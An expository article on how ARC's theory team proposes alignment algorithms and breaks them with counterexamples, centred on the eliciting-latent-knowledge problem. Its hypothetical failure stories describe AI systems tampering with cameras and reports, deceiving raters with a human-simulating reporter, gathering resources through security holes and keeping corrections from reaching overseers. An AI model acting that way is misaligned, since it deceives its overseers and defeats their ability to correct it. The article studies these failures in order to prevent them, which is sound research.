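# How the Alignment Research Center's theory team teaches researchers to propose algorithms and find counterexamples

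## ARC's theory team and the problem it works on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and much of its work has been theoretical. A researcher proposes an algorithm for training an AI system, then the researcher or a colleague looks for a case in which the algorithm would produce a system nobody wants. If they find one, they change the proposal or drop it and start again. Newcomers learn by doing this work with a more experienced researcher as adviser.

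Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, according to its team page. He previously ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. On its home page, ARC writes that it expects today's machine-learning techniques to produce severely misaligned systems if given enough computing power and data. Developers might adapt before the failures became catastrophic, but ARC would rather have methods ready that work at any scale. It therefore rejects an algorithm if anyone can tell a plausible story in which the algorithm fails, even if the story is unlikely.

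ARC once had a second team, ARC Evals, which tested what AI models can do. That team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and in December it became a separate non-profit, METR. METR now evaluates new models before their release and reviews AI companies' risk reports. The theory team now does all of ARC's research.

The theory team has always been tiny. *ARC is hiring!* (December 2021) listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and ARC hoped to add one or two more in early 2022. By 2023, when ARC published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, Jacob Hilton had become the third permanent member, and the team also had zero to three temporary members at a time. *Researcher (expression of interest)* (2025) gives four permanent members, again with zero to three temporary ones. Christiano, who had left to work on AI safety for the US government, announced in *Returning to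 ARC* (2026) that he was back as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research. He also said that ARC would probably grow fast over the following months. Until then, only a few people could show a newcomer how the work is done, which may be part of the reason so little about their way of teaching is in print.

### The diamond in the vault

The team's research direction comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report what it internally believes, even where humans cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a deliberately simplified example. In its 2023 and 2025 job postings, ARC still referred applicants to that report for its high-level agenda.

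To protect a diamond, its owner puts it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving machinery. The machines can be combined in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show if the vault took those actions. Humans judge from these predicted clips whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted clip that model rates highly. The owner has to understand the predicted footage but not the actions.

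But the search might find a plan that stops the robber, one that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The human judges see the same clip in each case and give it the same rating.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. Sufficiently sophisticated plans might get round any set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. Developers could also decline to build systems that choose plans nobody can understand. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues reply that such systems may work very well, in which case someone will probably build them despite the risk.

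Suppose the predictor correctly predicts a picture of a diamond *because* the robber is about to tamper with the camera. Its computation must then represent the tampering somewhere, or the prediction would have been wrong. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. The human judges lack that information, so Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares its internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

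The reporter needs training, but humans can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand. A first approach is to train it on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But two very different reporters would get a perfect score on the easy scenes.

One is the **direct translator**, the reporter ARC wants, which answers from what the AI system believes. The predictor might keep track of what occupies every point in space, while the owner thinks in coarser categories, such as the diamond being in the vault, in a robber's bag, or out of the country. The direct translator takes the diamond's position from the predictor and answers with the owner's category that matches it.

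The other is the **human simulator**, which computes what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use the predictor's inferences about events off camera.

Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer like this:

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The door holds and the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes |
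| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a fake no human could spot | No | Yes |

Training contains only scenes like the first two, so neither reporter makes any errors and the data do not favour either. If the humans who label the scenes ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake and matches the label, over the direct translator, which is penalised for answering truthfully.

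Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They don't claim it would be the human simulator, but under ARC's standard the doubt is enough that the proposer has to keep working. They also deliberately keep the problem narrow. They focus on clearly wrong answers to simple questions about the physical world, in cases where the system contains the right answer, and they set aside for later the borderline cases in which people might disagree about what counts as tampering.

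### From honest answers to estimates

From 2022 the team approached the same problem through the inner workings of neural networks. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how to formalize mathematicians' informal practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The result would be a heuristic argument, an argument about a formal object that is explicit enough for a machine to check but that new considerations can overturn. In its 2023 hiring notice, ARC placed this idea between formal proof and mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into programs people can read. Machines can check formal proofs, but the proofs are final, while interpretability produces accounts that are open to revision but need a human to understand them. ARC's *Competing with sampling*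 (2025) gives an example of how heuristic arguments could help. A detector classes an AI's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure indicates that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. Waiting for catastrophes to turn up would take around 10¹⁸ samples. If someone then shows that the first condition tends to bring the second with it, the estimate has to go up. ARC now aims to do without samples too, by computing a mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour from its weights with techniques such as cumulant propagation, which carries summary statistics forward from layer to layer.

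ARC connects heuristic arguments to the vault through an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. If a heuristic argument explains why a network does well on its training data, a new input on which the network does well for some other reason should stand out. In the vault, a picture of a diamond produced by a tampered camera would have a different explanation from one produced by an actual diamond. Even inside ARC, it is unclear how well this could work. Mike Winer, a researcher there who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete.

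### Why so much depends on judgement

In most of machine learning, researchers can test an idea by training a model, but this helps little with ELK. ARC worries about systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that clear signs of failure might not appear until the danger was very close. If a reporter answers honestly about a present-day network, that is only weak evidence that one would answer honestly about a system able to deceive all of its supervisors.

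So the researcher has to supply the test cases as well as the proposal. ARC says on its home page that it can rule out most algorithms on paper without implementing them, which lets it consider many ideas quickly. It also acknowledges that it may entirely miss methods that work because of some structure in realistic networks, which no imagined case would reveal.

This method demands a lot of the researcher. They could imagine endless cases, many of which would teach them nothing, so they have to choose which to think through. They also have to decide whether a proposal that has just failed is worth repairing. Christiano and colleagues say that they very rarely make a strategy or a counterexample fully precise before they feel they know which will win. At that stage they rely on research taste, the ability to judge, before the result is known, which problems, proposals and counterexamples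 deserve time.

Poor judgement of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. When Christiano returned in 2026, he counted two things in ARC's favour: its current bet is specific enough to be proved wrong, and if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months. That is quick for a theoretical programme but very slow for someone trying to learn from their mistakes. A counterexample that a colleague finds the same afternoon is much more useful to them.

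The newer work on estimates gets faster feedback from experiments. *AlgZoo*, a post on very small neural networks, describes comparing ARC's estimates with sampling by plotting the error against the computing power used, which exposes a bad estimate at once. A good score doesn't show that ARC chose the right quantity to estimate, or that the method could be extended to a network a million times larger.

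ARC has published no training programme or curriculum, in research taste or anything else. The phrase "counterexample-driven taste" comes from outsiders. ARC comes closest to the idea in its entry for MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. There it asks for the ability to do "productive research in the absence of formal problem statements" and explains that its own people spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalise a problem.

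The evidence of how ARC passes this ability on is spread across hiring notices, posts about method, mentoring pages and research papers in which proposals fail one after another. ARC's staff wrote most of it, often to recruit. ARC states its rules for proposing and breaking an algorithm and the background it wants in applicants. It also states on its current hiring page that most members first come as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. The claims that this arrangement trains people's judgement and that visitors leave with better taste are inferences from how ARC organises the work.

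## The rules for proposing and breaking an algorithm

In his blog post *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes how he switches between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, published later that year, divides these tasks between a builder, who proposes the algorithm, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails.

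Christiano wants to rule out "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He would like an algorithm that works however those facts turn out. This is why the standard is worst-case, and a single plausible **failure story** is enough to reject an algorithm. The story must describe how the algorithm could lead to serious misalignment, and it must not contradict anything known about the world.

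A proposal can also fail by being uncompetitive. Without this rule, the builder could win every round by proposing to build nothing. Christiano starts from an unaligned "benchmark", an ordinary training algorithm with no protection against misalignment, and rejects any proposal that can't compete with it. He sets no exact limit on the extra cost, though he says it matters a great deal whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much.

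### Why a higher bar might make the work faster

Christiano accepts that the task may be impossible, but he gives three reasons why it could be easier than it looks. It often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. The algorithm also has to work in toy cases, which are small enough to specify completely and work through by hand, so researchers can spend much of their time on those. And an algorithm that works in a wide range of strange cases has a good chance of working on future AI systems, whatever they look like.

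Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, compares this kind of reasoning to cryptography in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, which usually isn't true. A method that worked under that assumption would also work when nobody was listening, and if they couldn't find one, they would learn that they had to keep eavesdroppers out some other way. A commenter on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases.

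One commenter on *My research methodology* accepted only the last of Christiano's three reasons. The commenter argued that an algorithm has to survive every plausible story, so inventing single stories quickly doesn't help much, and worried that solutions to toy cases would fail in practice. Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they have an algorithm that handles all the toy cases and is hard to tell failure stories about, and that they were a long way from having one. He said it was an open question how close that algorithm would be to something that works, though he suspected it would have the right basic shape. His reply is a good defence of using toy cases to reject proposals, but it gives little reason to trust a proposal that passes.

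Another commenter pointed out that computer scientists use the same loop to write and check programs. The claim to establish is that there is at least one proposal that is safe in every plausible world.

∃x ∀y Safe(x, y)

It's hard to tackle both parts at once, so the loop alternates between them:

1. Choose a proposal *x* and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which *x* fails. If there is none, stop.
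3. Add that world to the list, and look for a new proposal that is safe in every world on the list.
4. Go back to step 2.

A new proposal therefore has to deal with all the earlier failures as well as the latest one. Step 2 differs from the programming version, where a computer can establish for some programs that no counterexample exists. An alignment researcher can only report that they haven't thought of one, which is all that Christiano's stated goal requires.

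### Three proposals and three failures

Christiano illustrates the method with three algorithms, each an attempt to repair the one before.

The first is **human feedback**, which works much like the SmartVault. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos humans will rate highly.

In the failure story, the predictive model makes better predictions about the world than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but no human can see. That influence makes it possible to hack the cameras and show the raters a fictional future, which can look much better than any real one. So the search picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to stage the fiction.

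Christiano checks the abstract story by filling in details, which should expose any contradiction in it. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or it might be given the job of designing a computing cluster and corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

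He told a related story in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), this time with feedback from real results instead of predicted videos. An AI in a data centre runs a warehouse's logistics. Reports on each week's results go back to the data centre and eventually become training data. If the AI cares about the reports and not the deliveries, it has a motive to tamper with the reports. Suppose it does so once, and people find out and add a training example that marks tampering as bad. That example fits two different lessons. The AI might learn to leave the reports alone and run the warehouse well, or it might learn that, once it has tampered, it must never let a correction get back to the data centre.

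A harmless version of the basic problem has already happened. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a network that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that a human observer thought it had grasped it. This is evidence that training on human ratings can find human blind spots, but the behavior is a long way from secretly gathering resources. In 2021, Christiano thought the full failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. He didn't need it to be likely to go looking for a better algorithm, because it was enough that nothing in the story contradicted what he knew about the world.

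**Iterated amplification** is meant to fix human feedback by giving raters AI assistants trained to point out consequences of a plan that a human would miss. Christiano groups it with several related schemes, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and he intends his failure story to cover them all.

The AI in this story learns about the world from a huge number of videos. Training tries many possible models of physics and keeps a good one, which can predict events the cameras never show, such as what code is running on someone's computer. These predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. But the search that produced the model was far more complex than anything the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results were too numerous to store in its weights. The assistants therefore can't split the work into pieces and check each one.

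The developers must now either refuse to use a model they can't check, which makes their AI uncompetitive, or use it and risk the AI finding a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras. The assistants have no access to the information that would reveal this. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives a simpler example in which an AI might learn a language from a large amount of text and seek power only when working in that language, where its overseers might be unable to catch it.

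**Imitative generalization** is meant to give humans access to what the AI has learned. It searches over models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, whereas ordinary training searches over models that people can't read. It looks for a model that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the same data, down to the next pixel of a video. If it works, the person can use the model to figure out whether someone is hacking the camera.

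To break it, Christiano imagines an AI that models the world as atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating them. In this scenario, the AI can easily read the training data off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. It learns to do this, and learns nothing explicit about how atoms relate to people, diamonds or anything else humans care about.

A simple score shows why the method wouldn't add the missing facts. Let *z* be the model the human reads and *D* the data. The search tries to maximise

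log P(z) + log P(D | z)

where the first term measures how plausible the model is and the second how well it predicts the data. Adding a fact *h*, such as which atoms make up the diamond, lowers the first term, since a longer description makes more claims that could be wrong. It does nothing for the second, because the trick already predicts the data. The search therefore prefers the model without *h*.

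One commenter objected that people would surely notice they couldn't predict the things they cared about, and would send the AI back to look for another model. Nobody in the thread answered. Sending it back wouldn't help by itself, since the same score would favour the same sort of model. But the humans would know that something was wrong, and the story doesn't explain why they would go ahead anyway.

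### Testing the failure story

Before accepting his own story about atoms, Christiano asks whether it is plausible and how he could change the algorithm to handle it.

The story is impossible, so the builder's proposal survives for now. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate every atom of a world that includes itself.

He then removes the impossible part of the story and examines what remains. A real AI would have to use shortcuts and high-level concepts for some parts of the world, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien to people. The data would again be easy to predict without any facts that connect the AI's concepts to human ones, so the same problem remains. Christiano concludes that something like this could probably happen, although more detail might reveal another contradiction. He goes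 back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

A counterexample can be wrong, so a breaker has to look for mistakes in it as seriously as they looked for the flaw in the algorithm. When they find one, they also have to ask whether the argument needed the mistaken part. Here it didn't, because the problem came from the gap between two sets of concepts, and the atoms were just an extreme way of describing that gap.

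### What to do when stuck

Christiano keeps several algorithms and several failure stories in mind at once, and what he does next depends on how they stand:

| Where things stand | What he does |
|---|---|
| A class of algorithms has no known failure story | Tries to tell one that breaks the whole class |
| He can't think of a failure story | Adds detail to the algorithm, which makes it easier to break |
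| The algorithm is precise and he still has no failure story | Implements it and sees how it works in practice |
| Every current algorithm looks doomed | Studies how they fail and designs a new one to handle those difficulties |
| Every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas | Adds detail to the failure stories and checks them for contradictions |
| He has many failure stories and no new algorithms | Tries to combine them into one story about why alignment could be impossible |

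He counts two of these outcomes as success. The better one is a precise algorithm that nobody can tell a failure story about. He wouldn't treat that algorithm as proven safe, and told a commenter that he would also want proofs of key properties where possible, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and tests under training conditions as bad as the argument allowed. The other successful outcome is a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which could at least show what extra assumptions any working method would need.

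Computer scientists commonly look for both a solution and a proof that none exists. The commenter who doubted the value of toy cases also quoted Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist. She said that she and her colleagues switched between the two whenever they got stuck, because a task they were trying to prove impossible might be possible.

When he checks old failure stories, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world and throws out every story that violates it. A builder who has run out of ideas could misuse this step. One commenter had designed an AI with three safety interlocks, which could fail only if the AI's model made one very unlikely error. He asked whether he could assume that the error was unlikely and throw out the story. The thread contains no reply. Under the worst-case standard he probably couldn't, because unlikely stories count too, and the same move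 would rescue almost any proposal. But Christiano's written rules don't specify which assumptions a builder may add.

### When is a story good enough?

Shah, who liked the method, asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. He pointed out that around 2016 people were already objecting to iterated amplification by asking how it could translate between two languages using people who knew only one of them. He wanted to know what had changed since then.

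Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so his bar is pretty low. But a low bar doesn't tell a researcher when to move on. He said he had probably always had a story about how iterated amplification might fail, yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, and there were too many possible problems to give each the attention it deserved. He also needed many worked examples to see clearly what safety required. He doesn't see a clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and inventing a new one, so researchers have to rely on their own taste to decide whether to repair or abandon a proposal.

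Shah also wondered what counted as a story. A breaker could always say that nobody fully controls what an AI learns, so it does something terrible in some situation its designers didn't foresee. Christiano agreed that he often starts there, but he wants to know what the AI learned and why this would lead it to kill people. He first describes a model that does well in training and is dangerous elsewhere. Then he looks for another model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If he finds one, he no longer has reason to think training would produce the dangerous model. If he doesn't, he adds another detail to the story and checks again.

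Christiano can't describe every one of a billion parameters, so at some point he has to decide that the story is plausible enough. Shah was an experienced alignment researcher who had read the rules and questioned their author, but he replied that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions or use the method himself yet. He meant this as a remark about his own abilities, not as a criticism.

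Christiano comes closest to explaining how people acquire this judgement when he compares them with other theorists. Someone designing an algorithm for networks might start with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two links between them. They learn which vague cases to take seriously by repeatedly making them precise and seeing what happens. He thinks people learn to judge failure stories in the same way. But he admits that the network theorist's intuition has a firmer basis, because a theorist can write down every link in a network, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world.

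### Strange stories and broken codes

Many people object that the AI systems in these stories are nothing like real ones, since no neural network learns to simulate atoms or applies a neat list of logical rules. Christiano replies that powerful AI systems will probably do things resembling logical deduction and physical modelling somewhere in their messier thinking. He doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking, and he knew of no alignment proposal that relied on the complexity. A large, messy network may be more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand all of it. If a method worked only in simple cases, he would discover that when he tried harder ones. His reply is weakest for methods that depend on some regularity in real networks that the toy cases leave out, a risk that ARC acknowledges.

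Shlegeris shows how easily people can misread a failure story as a prediction. If a hostile AI is searching for gaps in its overseers' defences, they should expect it to find even a rare one. The training process isn't hostile in this way, so if it could produce a few dangerous models among many safe ones, the risk depends on how common the dangerous ones are. Shlegeris writes that he had been confusing the two situations until just before he wrote the post. Christiano's method doesn't depend on this confusion, because he uses a failure story to decide whether to keep working, not to estimate the danger. But a reader who hears that a breaker has "ruled out" an algorithm could easily conclude that it would probably fail.

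Christiano uses the comparison with cryptography to answer people who ask whether research like this has ever worked. He writes that researchers in the early days of modern cryptography told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually became exact definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents. He hopes that alignment researchers are working towards a precise problem in the same way.

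Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about alignment, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Researchers have called systems secure because of proofs that covered less than people thought. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, gives an early example. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only if they could factor a certain large number. People called the system "provably secure", but the proof of its security depends on the assumption that factoring is hard.

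Christiano said he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases in which experts had made subtle and surprising mistakes. His impression was that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance and that systems fail because nobody makes security a priority. He guessed that even he, an outsider with a background in theory, could quickly find attacks that a typical security proof didn't cover. He also thought the comparison was imperfect, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about defending against one. He hadn't tested these expectations, although he thought trying would be a fun game. It would also be a useful exercise for someone learning to be a breaker, because the attacks are on record and they could check their guesses.

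### Christiano's odds in 2021

In 2021, Christiano guessed in *My research methodology* that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. This is a weaker claim than saying the strategy would work.

He based it partly on how much his own thinking had progressed in ten years, and partly on his experience that researchers can often either solve a theoretical problem or explain why they can't. He also felt strongly that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. In the comments he compared such misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has started recording every keystroke and sending it to a stranger. Insecure software might do this by default, but the behavior is so far from what anyone wanted that careful programmers should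 be able to rule it out.

Other commenters thought this made the problem sound much easier than it is. One commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse but real bridges rarely do. Another replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands up, while nobody could yet sketch the equivalent for AI. Christiano listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted researchers to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

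## A worked run: the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano describes each failure in *My research methodology* in a few paragraphs. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge applies the same method at length to a single problem, how to train an honest reporter for the SmartVault. In the notice for its early-2022 hiring round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told applicants that reading this report was probably the best way to understand its work, and that the report illustrated ARC's general method.

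### How a round works

A breaker can't describe a whole hypothetical world, but most of its details don't matter. In the report, the breaker only has to specify how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the training data arrive at their answers.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for some fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which. Once some nodes are known, such as the first half of a video and the vault's planned actions, a calculation called inference gives the probability of everything else. The predictor and the people have different nets because they divide the world into different concepts.

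A round has five steps:

| Step | Player | What they specify | In the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builder | A training strategy | Train the reporter on scenes where humans are sure of the answer |
| 2 | Breaker | A test case | The predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets |
| 3 | Builder | The reporter they want in that case | The direct translator |
| 4 | Breaker | A bad reporter that training could produce instead | The human simulator |
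| 5 | Builder | A challenge to the breaker's case | Real AI systems don't reason this neatly |

If the challenge in step 5 succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy, though they can often first revise the reporter they want, perhaps using ideas from the breaker's bad reporter. The challenge fails here. The Bayes-net case contains no contradiction and breaks no law of physics, so the strategy has to work in it under the worst-case standard.

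To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The breaker has a good case if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, but not if the robber replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could disagree about whether that is theft. Christiano and colleagues also avoid silly counterexamples, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary training methods to prevent those.

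### Better answers to learn from

In the first round, every label came from someone who had seen only the video and the list of actions. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene with what really happened.

Suppose a person could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer now gets a training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

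The breaker responds by improving the human simulator. The observer would understand the operator's trick if the operator explained it, so both share the same basic picture of the world. A reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred flaws, or as many as the available computing power allows. This reporter would miss the trick only when the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The training data therefore still don't favour the honest reporter. The two reporters' answers differ later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

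The builder therefore tries to teach people what the AI knows. AI assistants could help them run experiments, consider new hypotheses and learn new concepts. The operator could then invent tricks that no human could have invented before, and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, iterated amplification or some similar method has made these assistants honest, although they doubt this would be easy.

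The breaker can accept all of this and still win, with much the same objection that Christiano had used against iterated amplification. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Teaching people the same things could take far more computing power. For example, training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more than training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the builder's system has to stay competitive, people may never catch up with the predictor, and the breaker's reporter simulates the best-informed humans that the available computing power can produce.

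The builder could still challenge this by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to make that argument.

The builder next tries imitative generalization, which here means searching for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best. This fails as it did in Christiano's story about atoms, because the best net might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep those nodes but change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching the AI's concepts to human ones **ontology identification**, and the rest of the main report is about it.

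The team doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. If aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, we could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to ordinary objects. That might take a few years, even if working out the code from scratch would have taken tens of thousands. But the team wants to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net, and can't do that yet.

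So far, the breaker has needed only a single kind of bad reporter, one that simulates the people who label the data. Each time the builder finds better-informed labelers, the breaker has the reporter simulate them instead.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since better labels don't separate the two reporters, the builder starts looking at how they work inside. Training now minimises

errors on the training questions + λ × penalty

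where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder has to find something that costs the human simulator more than the direct translator.

Penalizing complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. The builder can widen this gap by training a reporter to answer just one question, since the translator then needs only a few concepts and the simulator still needs the entire human model.

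The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The simulator stays the same size, because people haven't become any more complicated, but the translator may have to connect human concepts to a much stranger model. To count the people in a room, it might have to start from molecules, then atoms, then fields as the predictor grows. If *H* is the complexity of the simulator and *T*(*n*) that of a translator for a predictor with *n* nodes, the builder loses once *T*(*n*) > *H*. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. They think other mismatches between concepts could cause the same problem, and they work through an exact version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.

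Penalizing **computation time** gives the builder a better chance. The simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even a simple question, while the translator might only need to look up the answer. Lookup could also become slow in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. But the improved simulator reasons as well as it can, so its running time can grow too, and the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

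The breaker replies that the training questions might be too easy for this to matter. Reading an encrypted message without the key is extremely hard, but the predictor can't do it either, so the translator has no advantage. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already solved but that would take the simulator a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset of such questions, and they leave it for further research. The breaker has found a plausible way for the strategy to fail, but hasn't defeated every version of it.

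The direct translator and the human simulator also differ in their **dependence on later variables**, which the builder can use. The predictor computes that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes everything the camera will show. Suppose the robber puts up a fake screen, which rips long after they have gone. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because the rip affects what a person watching the whole video would conclude.

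So the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's earliest values and redoing all the later work itself.

To break this, the breaker looks for a case where it becomes clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. A very competent robber first alters the camera so it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At this point the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that nobody will believe it happened. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training could produce a reporter that uses it, and that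 reporter would answer "yes" even if the diamond were going to be stolen.

### Two more attempts

The builder then notices that a direct translator works with only one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give gibberish if the nodes meant something else. But a human simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

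The breaker's new reporter stores a description of the real predictor and checks a few nodes against it before answering. If they match, it simulates a human, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. Storing the description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, but the predictor must also be big enough to make the penalties on complexity and time fail. A model of physics could be both, because it has a huge number of atoms that all obey a few laws. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model would also need to include the atoms' starting arrangement, including those that make up people. They doubt that this saves the proposal, but they don't consider the question settled.

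In the last attempt in the main report, the builder compares answers across many scenes. In one example, the vault's actions include an innocent-looking pattern of memory access. The predictor has learned that this pattern often leads to tampering, but people don't know this. In scenes with the pattern, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would have given tampering only a 1% chance, and the same for the vault stopping the robber, so when they see the diamond they consider the two equally likely and rarely suspect both at once.

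Christiano and colleagues estimate the answers each reporter would give:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator's answers make it look as if tampering somehow prevents the diamond from being safe. The builder can penalise suspicious relationships like this one.

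A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the relationship. It would first need to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But it might be able to learn this from a model only slightly better than the human one. Suppose the human net has *N* nodes, the slightly better model has 2*N* and the predictor has 10¹² × *N*. The reporter could then run the 2*N*-node model many times and still do less work than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is very far from watertight.

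The breaker counters the penalties on complexity, time and inconsistency by supposing that the predictor is huge and the human model has a fixed size. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197 of them, and the same idea defeated several kinds of submission. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes proposals that reward a reporter for giving different answers about scenes that look identical on camera. A human simulator could pass by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Other proposals tried to detect a human simulator by checking whether its workings could help predict people, and the breaker scrambled the workings. Both counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. Some contestants also let the reporter choose which few of the predictor's values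 to read. ARC broke those proposals with a counterexample that had "identical structure" to the one in which the robber tampers with the camera first.

### Learning to play both roles

A reader could use the report as a training exercise by stopping after each proposal and trying to find a counterexample, though Christiano and colleagues don't present it that way.

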